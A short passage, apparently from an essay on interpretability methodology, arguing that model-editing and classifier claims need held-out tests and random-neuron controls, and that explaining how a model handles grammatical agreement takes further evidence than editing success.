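Both aims require held-out tests and controls. Joshi and colleagues point to model edits that fail when someone rephrases the prompt, and to classifiers that stop working on new kinds of text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark without a control can also produce false positives. If editing random neurons fixes "The dog are" as often as editing the neurons a search selected, the search contributed nothing.

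The argument doesn't extend to explaining how a model handles agreement in general. Such an explanation requires evidence for the second and fourth claims in the table, however useful a neuron is for editing. Relying on a mechanism to predict behaviour in situations that nobody can test beforehand requires the same evidence.
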